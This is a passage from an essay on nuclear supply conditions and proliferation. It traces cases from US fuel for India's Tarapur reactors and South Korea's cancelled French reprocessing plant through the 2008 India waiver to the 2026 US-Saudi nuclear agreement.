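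Congress could stop the shipments only if both houses voted against them. The *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian records that on 18 September the House voted 298 to 98 to block the fuel. Six days later the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow it, after Carter had telephoned several wavering senators from Air Force One.

The administration had already added conditions to the second shipment to win a vote at home. According to the notes to Muskie (1980), *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie promised in writing to hold back the shipment until Tarapur needed it and to consult Congress first. He also promised to withhold it if India tested another device.

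### What the United States was afraid of losing

Fuel deliveries gave the United States leverage over India, but each one eventually added to the spent fuel that India could threaten to reprocess. By 1980 the spent fuel held more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so this was enough for more than a hundred.

Carter argued that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India could claim that Washington had broken the agreement and that India was therefore free to reprocess the spent fuel. Continued supply, he said, would keep the safeguards and other American controls on that fuel in place. He also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

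Rowen thought this amounted to paying a blackmailer. The United States would keep sending fuel until 1993, and India would then hold about two tonnes of plutonium and, on its own interpretation, have no obligations. He suggested that Congress approve the fuel only if India agreed to return the spent fuel, with the United States perhaps writing off some of India's debt for the station. India had a 40-year loan at 0.75 percent interest and had repaid only $11 million of the $72 million.

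Rowen's proposal dealt with the actual danger better than a plain yes or no would have. American officials had considered returning the spent fuel to the United States a couple of years earlier, but dropped the idea because there were too few shipping casks and, Rowen supposed, because storing the fuel there would be a problem. He was also less worried than the administration that India would turn to Moscow, because the Soviet Union generally made its customers send spent fuel back.

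It was also unclear how soon a refusal would hurt India. Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, understood that India had enough fuel to run Tarapur until the beginning of 1983. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*, Muskie (1980) reported that India's foreign minister had told him in October 1980 that India needed the second shipment at once, because delays had forced the station to run below capacity. Muskie asked for a separate estimate. Both claims could be true if India was running the reactors slowly to save fuel. If Gilinsky was right, India had more than two years to find another supplier before the reactors stopped.

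### France takes over

American officials were themselves looking for another fuel supplier for India's Tarapur reactors. *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, the abstract of a historian's conference paper, dates the idea to late 1979. The officials wanted a supplier that was neither American nor Soviet, and settled on France. French deliveries would keep the reactors running without giving Moscow more influence.

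The change took almost three years. In April 1981, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, an aide to President Reagan told Indian officials that the United States was ending supply but would still control the spent fuel. In July 1982 Reagan and Gandhi agreed that France would provide the fuel under the 1963 agreement. India kept the station running, and the United States kept safeguards on the fuel. The full-scope condition remained in American law but did not bind France, which had no similar rule.

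France could replace nearly all of the fuel, so the American refusal put almost no pressure on India. Rival sellers usually weaken a refusal by accident or for profit, but here the United States helped arrange its own replacement because it wanted to end the dispute and keep its controls on the fuel it had already supplied.

The dispute over the plutonium continued. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* describes uranium being enriched for Tarapur in the 1980s, still under the agreement with the United States. India maintained that the plutonium in this fuel, too, would be legally free for use in bombs in about 1993. When the agreement expired that year, India did not act on the claim, and in 1994 it concluded a new agreement with the IAEA that kept safeguards on Tarapur. The worst outcome Carter had feared never happened, although the French fuel may have helped prevent it.

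### What the cut-offs achieved

India never accepted full-scope safeguards, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the requirement. India refused partly because French fuel was available, but also because full-scope safeguards would have opened CIRUS to inspectors and ended its freedom to make plutonium for explosives. The United States was asking India to give up its option to build a bomb in exchange for fuel for one power station. Rowen told the Senate that Indian acceptance had "never been in the cards", because Indian governments had claimed a right to nuclear explosives since the 1950s.

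Congress probably made the condition harder to accept by imposing it after India had already put Tarapur under safeguards as agreed. An Indian official could reasonably wonder whether a second concession would make the fuel supply any more secure than the first had.

Rules elsewhere did become stricter, but the fuel cut-off deserves only limited credit. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was a response to India's 1974 test, before the main dispute over Tarapur. According to the National Security Archive, the consensus for tougher controls developed only after the Gulf War exposed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. The group then adopted the full-scope condition that France had resisted in 1975.

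Miller argues that sanctions mainly deter governments that have not yet started a weapons programme. That could still be true, since India was well past that point. But a government watching the Tarapur case would have seen two presidential overrides and a friendly substitute supplier as well as a cut-off. Rowen reported that many Europeans and Japanese he had talked to took the continued shipments as a sign that Washington was not serious. This is one opponent's account of his own conversations, but it suggests that the delay made US policy less credible abroad.

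The 1990s provide a rough test of whether the condition failed because France supplied fuel. After the 1963 agreement expired, France stopped supplying Tarapur because by then it also required full-scope safeguards. India bought fuel from China in the mid-1990s and from Russia in 2001. It had fewer willing sellers than in 1982, but it still refused to open all its plants to inspection, and in 1998 it tested devices that it openly called nuclear weapons.

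## When did nuclear conditions hold?

In January 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have given it plutonium for nuclear weapons. The United States had threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor, Canada had delayed a reactor deal, and the French president had put off approving the plant. South Korea's suppliers could refuse to deliver because it was still waiting for much of what it wanted, whereas India's reactors were already running when its suppliers hardened their terms.

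### How South Korea tried to get plutonium

President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme, the 890 Project, in the early 1970s. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified records, links his decision to the Nixon administration's withdrawal of 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. Park feared that the United States would abandon his country if wider American interests required it.

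A 1956 agreement required South Korea to get American consent before reprocessing fuel that the United States had supplied. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) describes how South Korean officials looked for technology and fuel outside the agreement. In January 1972 they asked two American companies and one Japanese company about reprocessing technology, but gave up when the US government objected. They approached France that May. They also negotiated with Canada for a CANDU power reactor, which runs on natural uranium, and for a research reactor that would have given them more control over the plutonium in its spent fuel. In April 1975 they signed a contract for a reprocessing plant with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN).

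American officials noticed South Korea's interest in nuclear weapons early. In July 1974 the outgoing American ambassador reported a "visceral feeling" at the embassy that senior South Korean defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. In November a French diplomat told an American official that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to both South Korea and Pakistan. Two months later American intelligence agencies concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years.

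South Korean officials insisted that the plant was a small training facility. When Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, met South Korea's ambassador in October 1975, American officials pointed out that a year of uninterrupted operation could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs. The ambassador conceded that this was "devastating".

South Korea was willing to accept inspection. The IAEA's board approved safeguards for the plant in September 1975, and South Korean officials would also give American technicians unlimited access, according to an embassy cable published by the National Security Archive. But Myron Kratzer, a senior State Department official, replied that the main worry was having a plutonium plant in South Korea at all. Inspectors might detect a diversion, but if Park then expelled them, he would still have the plant.

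### What Canada and the United States threatened to withhold

Canada used its planned reactor sale to make South Korea ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the National Assembly had put off since 1968. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Park accepted the Canadian ultimatum on 7 March 1975, and the assembly ratified the treaty that month. South Korean officials still hoped to buy the research reactor as well as the power reactor, although Canadian officials thought Canada was unlikely ever to sell it. Seoul may therefore have agreed partly because it misjudged what it would get in return.

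Ratification brought South Korea's nuclear plants under IAEA inspection, so Park would have found it harder to make plutonium unnoticed. But he did not formally suspend the weapons programme until December 1976.

Canada also obtained a veto over the reprocessing of fuel from its reactors. In the summer of 1975 South Korea accepted the American view that the United States had a similar veto over fuel from American reactors. The two vetoes would have left the French plant with little or no fuel that it could lawfully process. But they would have worked only if Park kept his promises once he had the plant, so the Ford administration demanded that he cancel it.

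This went further than any condition South Korea had accepted. The 1956 agreement covered American materials and facilities, but the plant was French. South Korean officials also complained of discrimination, because Japan was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France without American opposition. American officials answered that Japan had a bigger nuclear programme and had made its plans years earlier. Richard Sneider, the new American ambassador in Seoul, added that Japan did not face North Korea across a demilitarised zone.

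The main threat was to the $249 million in US Export-Import Bank credits that South Korea wanted for Kori-2, its second American power reactor. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* told Kissinger in 1975 that the embassy could warn Seoul that it was putting this loan at risk. The threat was credible partly because the responsible congressional committees had warned the administration that they would probably not approve the credits unless South Korea gave up the reprocessing plant.

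It still failed at first. When Sneider raised the loan with the acting foreign minister on 8 September, the minister said South Korea could not cancel the contract and keep its credibility with France. He refused again on 23 October. By then French companies were discussing selling South Korea two power reactors, which might have replaced the American ones.

Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, advised Kissinger the following month to increase the pressure. They thought Park was partly bluffing and that he expected Washington to back down. They acknowledged that the United States had less leverage when South Korea could buy from someone else. They proposed withdrawing the request for the Kori-2 credits if Park went ahead. The plan did not include breaking existing fuel contracts, ending private nuclear trade or threatening the alliance.

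Kratzer's bureau thought that Park might not yet have decided to build a weapon, and questioned how hard the United States could press a treaty member over a small plant that looked compatible with peaceful uses. It was prepared to accept the plant if Americans were closely involved in running it.

It is uncertain how far the United States threatened the alliance. Habib and Lord wanted to tell Seoul that cancellation was of "key importance" to the whole relationship, a message that a South Korean official could easily hear as a threat. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes the United States as threatening to rupture the security alliance, especially after 1975. When Burr published his collection in 2017, the records of some important meetings were still partly or wholly closed, so American officials may have been blunter in private than the available papers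 show.

### Why France did not complete the sale

South Korea's resistance depended on France being willing to build the plant, and the French government was divided. The atomic energy commission, which exported nuclear technology to help pay for France's own programme, wanted to go ahead, and so did Prime Minister Jacques Chirac. But President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted better relations with Washington. Cancelling the contract himself would have provoked a fight with Gaullists in his government, so he delayed his approval and asked President Ford to get South Korea to cancel.

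France had little to lose from cancellation. Bertrand Goldschmidt, its representative on the IAEA's board, told American officials that there "wasn't much money in reprocessing sales". France would not object if South Korea compensated the French company.

France also wanted American help with its own nuclear forces. Ford had approved extra help with ballistic missiles in June 1975, though Congress still had to clear it, and in November French officials asked about a powerful American computer. Choi and Lee argue that this cooperation helped change Giscard's mind. The United States had reason to treat France as a partner in stopping the sale, and it tried not to look like a competitor for South Korean orders. American officials told Sneider that they did not want to keep France from selling reactors or fuel-making plants to South Korea.

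France later took over the supply to Tarapur that the United States was withholding. In South Korea, France withheld the plant but could still sell less sensitive equipment, so its commercial interests conflicted less with American policy.

### Why did Park give way?

South Korea faced pressure from Washington and delay from Paris in the same week. On 8 December Sneider pressed the prime minister to cancel. According to *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), Philip Habib then repeated the request to Park's secretary-general. Between 10 and 12 December an SGN representative told a South Korean nuclear official that Giscard was withholding approval because he doubted that Seoul's intentions were purely peaceful.

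By 19 December a South Korean vice minister was asking how much more civil nuclear help the United States would provide. In *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), a telegram to Sneider, the State Department said his questions might be the first sign that Seoul was reconsidering, but that Seoul might also drag out the talks and only postpone the reprocessing plant. It told Sneider to go directly to Park if no positive answer came. Once Park cancelled the plant, the United States would discuss help with less sensitive projects, such as a plant to make reactor fuel.

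The deputy prime minister told Sneider on 14 January that South Korea had "come a long way" towards changing its position, according to *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976). He asked Washington not to rush and wanted assurances about what it would do in return. Sneider replied that cancelling immediately would make American cooperation possible and avoid trouble with the Canadians. South Korea cancelled that month. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow".

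Scholars disagree about what changed Park's mind. Choi and Lee conclude that he gave up the plant when he realised France would not deliver it. Several earlier studies credit American security promises, including Ford's assurance to Seoul that he would keep American troops and nuclear weapons in South Korea. Han (2023), in *The Failed Plan*, objects that these studies show only that the promises and the cancellation came at about the same time. He argues that the offer of civil nuclear cooperation persuaded Seoul.

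South Korean officials asked detailed questions about nuclear help in December and January, which fits Han's account. But a government that had already decided to give way would also have good reason to ask for something in return, so Han's objection to the security explanation applies to his own as well. Historians may never settle the matter, because South Korean records of how Park made his decisions may no longer exist.

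The order of events supports a narrower conclusion, that the threat to the Kori-2 loan probably mattered more once Park could no longer count on France. The threat did not change South Korea's position in September or October, while the French deal was moving forward. South Korean officials began to shift in December, when American pressure had grown and the French company had told them that its president was holding back.

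### Taiwan's promise and its research reactor

Taiwan also depended on the United States for its security, but it yielded less clearly. IAEA inspectors discovered attempts to produce weapons-grade plutonium and enrich uranium, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo’s Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). In September 1976 Chiang Ching-kuo, then premier, promised that Taiwan would not develop facilities to reprocess spent fuel.

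American officials then had to find out whether he meant it. They secretly confronted Taiwan's leaders in 1976, 1977 and 1978. In an account published by the Carnegie Endowment, a historian judges that even these high-level approaches had "incomplete success". According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, Taiwan kept Washington unsure whether it had really abandoned the work.

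Taiwan's promise was harder to check than South Korea's cancellation. American officials could see whether France was building a plant in South Korea, but Taiwanese scientists could continue suspicious research in existing laboratories and describe it as civilian. The United States had plenty of leverage over Taiwan, but it had to keep looking for breaches to use that leverage.

According to the National Security Archive, the United States and the IAEA put pressure on Taiwan again in the late 1980s, and Taiwan closed its research reactor. Inspectors can confirm that a reactor is shut far more easily than they can judge the purpose of an experiment. Closing it also ended the supply of new spent fuel. But the closure came more than ten years after Chiang's promise, so the 1976 agreement is weak evidence that dependence on the United States was enough to secure compliance.

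### Brazil and Pakistan

West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil power reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States pressed it to sell only the reactors, but West Germany kept the contract. It relied on American troops for its defence, as South Korea did, so military dependence does not always make an ally comply.

West Germany had more at stake in Brazil than France had in South Korea, because the sensitive plants were part of a larger package and withdrawing them could have cost it the reactor orders as well. The deal also weakened American pressure on Brazil, because in theory it would have given Brazil enough enrichment capacity to fuel its two reactors itself.

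The case also made it harder to argue with the South Korean government. Habib and Lord worried that if South Korea got a reprocessing plant soon after Brazil, and probably Pakistan, the suppliers' new promises of restraint would mean little.

Brazil later ran a separate nuclear programme without safeguards. The German contract did not prevent this, because its safeguards applied only to what West Germany supplied.

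Pakistan was negotiating for a French reprocessing plant at the same time as South Korea. France eventually withdrew from that sale too, and Canada stopped supplying fuel for Pakistan's power reactor. But the reactor ran on natural uranium, and Pakistan learned to make the fuel itself. It also turned to centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb without plutonium, so Pakistan no longer needed the French plant. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

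### Comparing the explanations

France withdrew from its sales to both Pakistan and South Korea, but only South Korea stopped its weapons programme. A shortage of suppliers was therefore not enough to stop a programme. Pakistan lost one route to a bomb when France withdrew, but it was willing to spend years developing another.

Early detection does not explain the difference either. The same diplomat confirmed both French sales to American officials in November 1974. That gave them time to act before either plant was running, but it was enough only in South Korea. In Taiwan, early discovery led to a promise that American officials then had to police for years.

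The two governments had different reasons for wanting a bomb. Pakistan's main rival, India, had just tested a nuclear device, and no ally had an army in Pakistan to defend it. Park's reason depended much more on what the United States did. In June 1975 he told American journalists that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. He may have been bargaining, but his statement implied that he might do without a bomb as long as American protection lasted.

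A government's commitment to a weapon is a risky explanation, because we may call a government uncommitted only because it gave up. For South Korea, some of the evidence of commitment predates the cancellation. In their November memorandum, Habib and Lord noted that the officials running the weapons programme had become more sober about the obstacles. They also stated that Park had not changed his orders, so the programme was still under way when the pressure increased.

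Security dependence as an explanation fits South Korea and Taiwan best, but threatening to withdraw American protection might also have made Park want a bomb more, because doubts about that protection had pushed him towards one. State Department officials suspected that Kissinger had at first hesitated to put "undue pressure on an already uncertain ally". Lodal and Elliott warned that South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a weapon would remain even if the United States stopped the plant.

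Trade may also have mattered. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work Choi and Lee discuss, argues that South Korea and Taiwan relied heavily on a world market led by the United States and could have lost access to it by building a bomb. Both also relied on American protection, so these two cases cannot show which dependence mattered more.

South Korea also bears on the disagreement between Gheorghe and Miller over how a protected ally responds when another supplier offers easier terms. Park first accepted the French offer and used it to bargain with Washington, as Gheorghe's theory would predict. He later gave up the plant to protect his relationship with the United States, as Miller's theory would. But by then Giscard was withholding approval, so Park never had to choose between American support and a French plant he was certain to get.

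### Fuel that has to go back

Russia's fuel agreement for the Bushehr reactor in Iran relies less on persuading the buyer to give something up. Russia supplies the fuel in stages, and Iran must return it once it is spent. If both sides comply, the plutonium in the spent fuel leaves Iran instead of accumulating as it did at Tarapur.

The timing also favours the supplier. If Iran refuses to return old fuel, Russia can delay the next load, which is a smaller step than ending all cooperation. Iran would find it hard to replace Russian fuel quickly because manufacturers design fuel assemblies for a particular type of reactor.

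But spent fuel is too hot and radioactive to ship straight away, so it has to cool for several years in a pool beside the reactor. Some plutonium therefore stays in Iran at any given time, and safeguards have to cover it until it leaves. Russia must also be willing to withhold fresh fuel when a shipment of spent fuel is overdue, even though it wants to be paid and to keep Iran as a partner.

The return requirement also did not restrict what Iran did outside Bushehr. Iran enriched uranium in its own plants, which did not depend on Russian fuel. Even full compliance would show only that Iran was not using the Bushehr reactor's plutonium for a bomb.

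## Why do suppliers relax nuclear conditions for partners?

In 2008 the United States persuaded the other nuclear suppliers to exempt India alone from the condition it had pressed on the country for thirty years. India could now buy foreign reactors and fuel without opening all its plants to inspection, joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty or giving up its weapons. India's position had barely changed since the Tarapur dispute, but American officials now wanted it as a partner as China's power grew, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors.

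### The bargain with India

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the outline of a nuclear deal on 18 July 2005. India would separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civil plants under IAEA safeguards. It would also sign an Additional Protocol for the civil plants, which would give inspectors more information and wider access, and keep its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, Bush would ask Congress to change American law and ask other suppliers to change their rules.

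India's separation plan of March 2006 classified 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, as civil. Foreign suppliers had already required safeguards on six of those, so the plan extended safeguards to eight more. India kept the other eight and its fast breeder reactors outside safeguards, and it would decide for itself which future reactors to classify as civil.

The Hyde Act, which Congress passed in December 2006, let the president exempt India from the full-scope condition in the 1978 Act. The exemption ends if India sets off another nuclear device. Congress also tried to limit India's ability to withstand a cut-off. Any fuel reserve for India was to match "reasonable reactor operating requirements", and if the United States stopped its exports, it was to try to keep other suppliers from replacing them. In 1982 the United States had instead helped arrange French fuel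 for Tarapur.

Indian negotiators, too, had learned from Tarapur and wanted protection against a cut-off. In the 123 agreement, signed in October 2008, the United States promises to support a fuel reserve to cover the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies are interrupted, the two governments are to convene a group of friendly suppliers, including Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. This conflicts with the statute, under which American officials are to keep other sellers out after a cut-off. Bush told Congress that the fuel promises were political commitments and not legally binding. The Indian government replied that only the text of the agreement bound it.

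The agreement doesn't mention nuclear tests. Either side can end it with a year's notice, and the United States can then ask for its equipment and material back if it pays compensation. But the governments must first consider whether a changed security environment, or similar action by another state, led to the dispute. If China or Pakistan tested first, India could use this clause to argue that its own test was excusable. American law would still end the exemption, so the clause doesn't guarantee India fuel. The reserve would protect India better, because a country with decades of fuel in storage loses little when deliveries stop.

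### How the reluctant suppliers gave way

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any of its then 45 members could have blocked India's exemption. When the group met in August 2008, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others asked for changes. They wanted the exemption to stop trade if India conducted a nuclear test, require regular reviews of India's conduct, and ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India.

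The Bush administration lobbied the holdout governments at the highest level. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the promise not to test, and the group adopted the exemption the next day. The exemption refers to India's commitments but does not automatically end trade if India tests. Members can call a consultation after a test, and some of the holdouts stated on the record that they would expect trade to end then. But by that time Russia and France might have reactors and fuel contracts in India to protect.

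Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal. Its defenders pointed to the eight extra reactors; decades of refusing to trade had brought no comparable gain. In their view, the suppliers got something in return for giving up a condition that India was never going to meet.

Critics replied that India had chosen which plants to open to inspectors, so the eight reactors were not the ones that mattered most. Imported fuel for the civil reactors would also free India's own scarce uranium for military use. In 2007 and 2008 India's mines could not keep up with demand, and its power reactors ran at roughly half capacity. The suppliers therefore dropped their condition when the refusal to trade was hurting India more than it had for years, though the shortage might never have led an Indian government to accept full-scope safeguards.

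Critics also objected to the precedent of giving India nuclear trade without requiring it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when other countries had joined and accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities in exchange for that trade. Pakistan asked for the same treatment but did not get it. China sold Pakistan more reactors anyway, claiming that it had promised them before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004. China was already supplying Pakistan long before India's waiver, so the waiver probably did not cause these sales, but it made them harder to object to.

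The United States did most of the diplomatic work to open India's nuclear market, but its competitors were free to sell there too. Squassoni (2026) notes in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead* that American officials fully expected reactor sales, but India turned to other partners, including France. A 2010 Indian law discouraged American vendors by exposing equipment suppliers to claims after an accident.

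### Who keeps track of the uranium?

A supplier can use its consent rights only if it knows where its material is. If Canadian and Kazakh uranium go through the same Indian fuel plant, the atoms mix, and accountants have to assign a share of the output to each country of origin. They then follow each share through the reactor and into the plutonium in the spent fuel. IAEA inspectors check that material in civil plants stays there, but they do not normally track it by country of origin for a supplier.

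The United States, Canada and Australia wanted India to report on the material they supplied. Indian officials answered that IAEA inspection was enough, and that separate reports would repeat the IAEA's work and intrude on India's programme. Without the reports, a supplier could still learn from the IAEA that nothing was missing, but could not easily tell whether India had reprocessed the material it had supplied, or how much plutonium remained subject to the supplier's conditions.

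Canada signed a nuclear agreement with India in 2010, but the two governments did not settle how it would work until 2012. Canada accepted receiving information through a joint committee, and in 2015 the Canadian company Cameco contracted to supply about 3,000 tonnes of uranium.

Australia signed its nuclear agreement with India in 2014. John Carlson, who had run Australia's safeguards office, warned that it fell short of the country's usual terms on tracking and on consent to reprocessing. In 2015, a parliamentary committee recommended that Australia hold back sales until India met several conditions. The government brought the agreement into force that November without waiting for India to meet them, and maintained that it could account for Australian material.

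The Hyde Act required the US president to keep a detailed account of American nuclear exports to India. Talks on tracking these exports were stalled until President Obama visited New Delhi in January 2015, when the two governments announced a "breakthrough understanding". According to press accounts at the time, the United States gave up separate tracking and would rely on IAEA reports and regular consultations. None of the three suppliers published its detailed arrangement, so outsiders know more about what each asked for than what each got. Keeping the terms private also makes them hard for a legislature to enforce.

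### The Emirati pledge and its escape clause

In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates accepted stricter terms than American law required. It promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, and to bring an Additional Protocol into force. American officials came to call this combination the "gold standard".

The Emirates gave up little that it needed when it pledged not to enrich uranium. It had no enrichment industry to close and could buy fuel abroad more cheaply than it could make it. The pledge also helped reassure Congress. When the Emirates chose a South Korean consortium to build its reactors later that year, it still needed the American agreement because the design contained American technology.

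The Emirati negotiators secured protection in case neighbouring countries weren't held to the same pledge. A minute attached to the agreement guarantees the Emirates terms no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the Emirates can ask for details and for talks on amending its own agreement. The pledge wouldn't be cancelled automatically, and an amendment would need American consent and another review by Congress. But if the United States makes a concession to a neighbour, Abu Dhabi is likely to request the same.

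### What Saudi Arabia obtained

Few partners have followed the Emirates in accepting the gold standard. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 American agreements in force, of which only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet it. Congress let an agreement with Vietnam take effect in 2014 without it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the United States insisted on the full renunciation in the Middle East, where it worried more about proliferation, and talks with Jordan and Saudi Arabia stalled.

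The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* quotes the Saudi energy minister as saying openly in 2019 that the kingdom wanted "to go for the full cycle" of nuclear fuel. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has also said that the kingdom would get a nuclear weapon if Iran did.

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, and President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. The agreement sets up a two-year joint study of enrichment and of conversion, the chemical step before enrichment. It does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology, and it does not give advance consent to Saudi enrichment. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another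 country after ten years.

Analysts disagree about how much enrichment the U.S.-Saudi agreement would permit. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) describes a pathway to enrichment of up to 20 percent. War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* reads the limit as 5 percent unless the United States agrees to more after a separate study. The two readings are compatible if 20 percent is the highest level the United States could agree to after that study.

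War on the Rocks' analyst thinks that a 5 percent enrichment limit, with inspection, would keep Saudi Arabia a reasonable distance from weapons material. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that enriching to 3–5 percent takes most of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are the kind a bomb needs. At 5 percent purity, those seven sit among about 140 atoms, so the plant has already removed about 860 of the roughly 990 atoms it must remove to reach weapons grade. The limit would make a violation easier to recognise, but it would leave little further enrichment needed for weapons material.

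Supporters also rely on a ban on transferring restricted data, the legal category that covers how enrichment works. American staff might run a plant as a "black box", with its technology hidden from Saudi employees. War on the Rocks' analyst reads the ban as requiring this, while FDD finds no black-box terms in the agreement and expects any to come from separate talks. The nearest precedent is URENCO, a European company whose plant operators cannot see the design of the centrifuges they run. Squassoni notes that some American staff and regulators still received classified details for safety reasons, and that nobody has tried this method in a country that lacks its own centrifuge knowledge.

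### Inspection without the Additional Protocol

According to Menton, the United States had required an Additional Protocol of its partners since George W. Bush's presidency. The only exceptions are Argentina and Brazil, which have their own regional inspection system. A defence law for the 2020 fiscal year restricted the submission of agreements with countries that lacked the protocol. The administration used a waiver, which it sent to Congress in 2025, according to *Nuclear deal that would permit uranium enrichment by Saudi Arabia in limbo* (Winkie and Cohen, 2026).

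Saudi Arabia accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA will carry out, instead of an Additional Protocol. The agreement adds short-notice inspections and fuller declarations to the safeguards that already apply to the kingdom's declared nuclear material. But the extra access is limited to "covered sites", those tied to cooperation with the United States. Under an Additional Protocol, inspectors could ask to look for undeclared work elsewhere in the country.

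The restriction should matter only if Saudi Arabia breaks its promise to do all its sensitive work with the United States at covered sites, which is the case the protocol was designed for. War on the Rocks' analyst replies that the IAEA could still demand a special inspection, and that it reported Iran to the UN Security Council under an ordinary safeguards agreement. That is true, but special inspections are confrontational and are used when inspectors already suspect a particular place. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, has called the Saudi provisions satisfactory. His judgement carries weight, though he would have had little to gain from criticising access that his agency was about to receive.

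### Would Russia or China have sold on easier terms?

Saudi Arabia has long warned that it could work with China or Russia instead of the United States, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has used the same point to defend the US-Saudi agreement. The kingdom agreed to work with American industry and "qualified suppliers" on its reactors and fuel, a reportedly exclusive arrangement that would keep China and Russia out. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a Potential US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* says exclusivity would also prevent help from countries such as Pakistan that might impose fewer controls.

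The warning is believable for reactors, which both Russia and China sell without demanding that the buyer renounce enrichment. It is less convincing for enrichment technology, which Menton observes neither country has shown much interest in transferring to its customers. Foreign competition can therefore explain why the United States stopped insisting that Saudi Arabia renounce enrichment, but not why the agreement sets out a path to an enrichment plant. Pakistan, which has centrifuges, might be a more worrying source, but it could not offer the large modern reactors that Saudi Arabia also wants.

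Squassoni suggests another reason for including enrichment. She doubts that the United States could legally hold Saudi Arabia to buying American reactors, and thinks the prospect of enrichment would give the kingdom a strong reason to follow through. She puts the value of a handful of reactors at $40 billion to $60 billion. If she is right, the American government has a motive to keep enrichment possible whatever the study finds. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said there is no near-term reason to bring enrichment to a country without a reactor.

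Exclusivity does give the supplier some leverage. An analyst in War on the Rocks describes it as a veto over Saudi nuclear projects, because the sites, the studies and the fuel all depend on American participation. The veto works for as long as the kingdom values that participation. The right to take equipment back is weaker, and the Center on Global Energy Policy judges that it would be extremely difficult to use without Saudi cooperation. Two side letters, which the administration has kept classified, may specify how long the exclusivity lasts and whether it depends on enrichment.

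### Congress and the demand about Israel

The day after the signing, Trump announced that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. An official told The Times of Israel that the signed text contained no such requirement (*Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*). Saudi Arabia maintains that it would need a clear path to a Palestinian state before joining.

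For years, the nuclear terms of the Saudi agreement were part of a larger bargain in which both the Biden and Trump administrations sought Saudi recognition of Israel. American negotiators therefore had reasons to relax those terms that were unrelated to reactors, and recognition would not stop anyone from diverting uranium. Squassoni predicted in July that the Saudis would wait, because the review period put more pressure on Washington than on them. Congress has 90 days of session to object, and an agreement submitted too late would have gone to the next Congress. Trump submitted the text a month later without a Saudi concession on Israel, though he insisted that his demand still stood.

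Senators from both parties objected to the terms. In late 2025 the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Jim Risch, joined its senior Democrat in calling for a gold-standard agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. A year later he was urging fellow Republicans to accept the weaker agreement. On 15 October, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, announced a resolution to block the deal.

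The Senate had not yet voted by 3 December, and WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reported that aides from both parties expected a close result. The agreement can take effect after 14 December unless both houses reject it. Trump wants the deal and could veto a rejection, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds majority in each house. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and the new Congress could still make the agreement difficult to carry out, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

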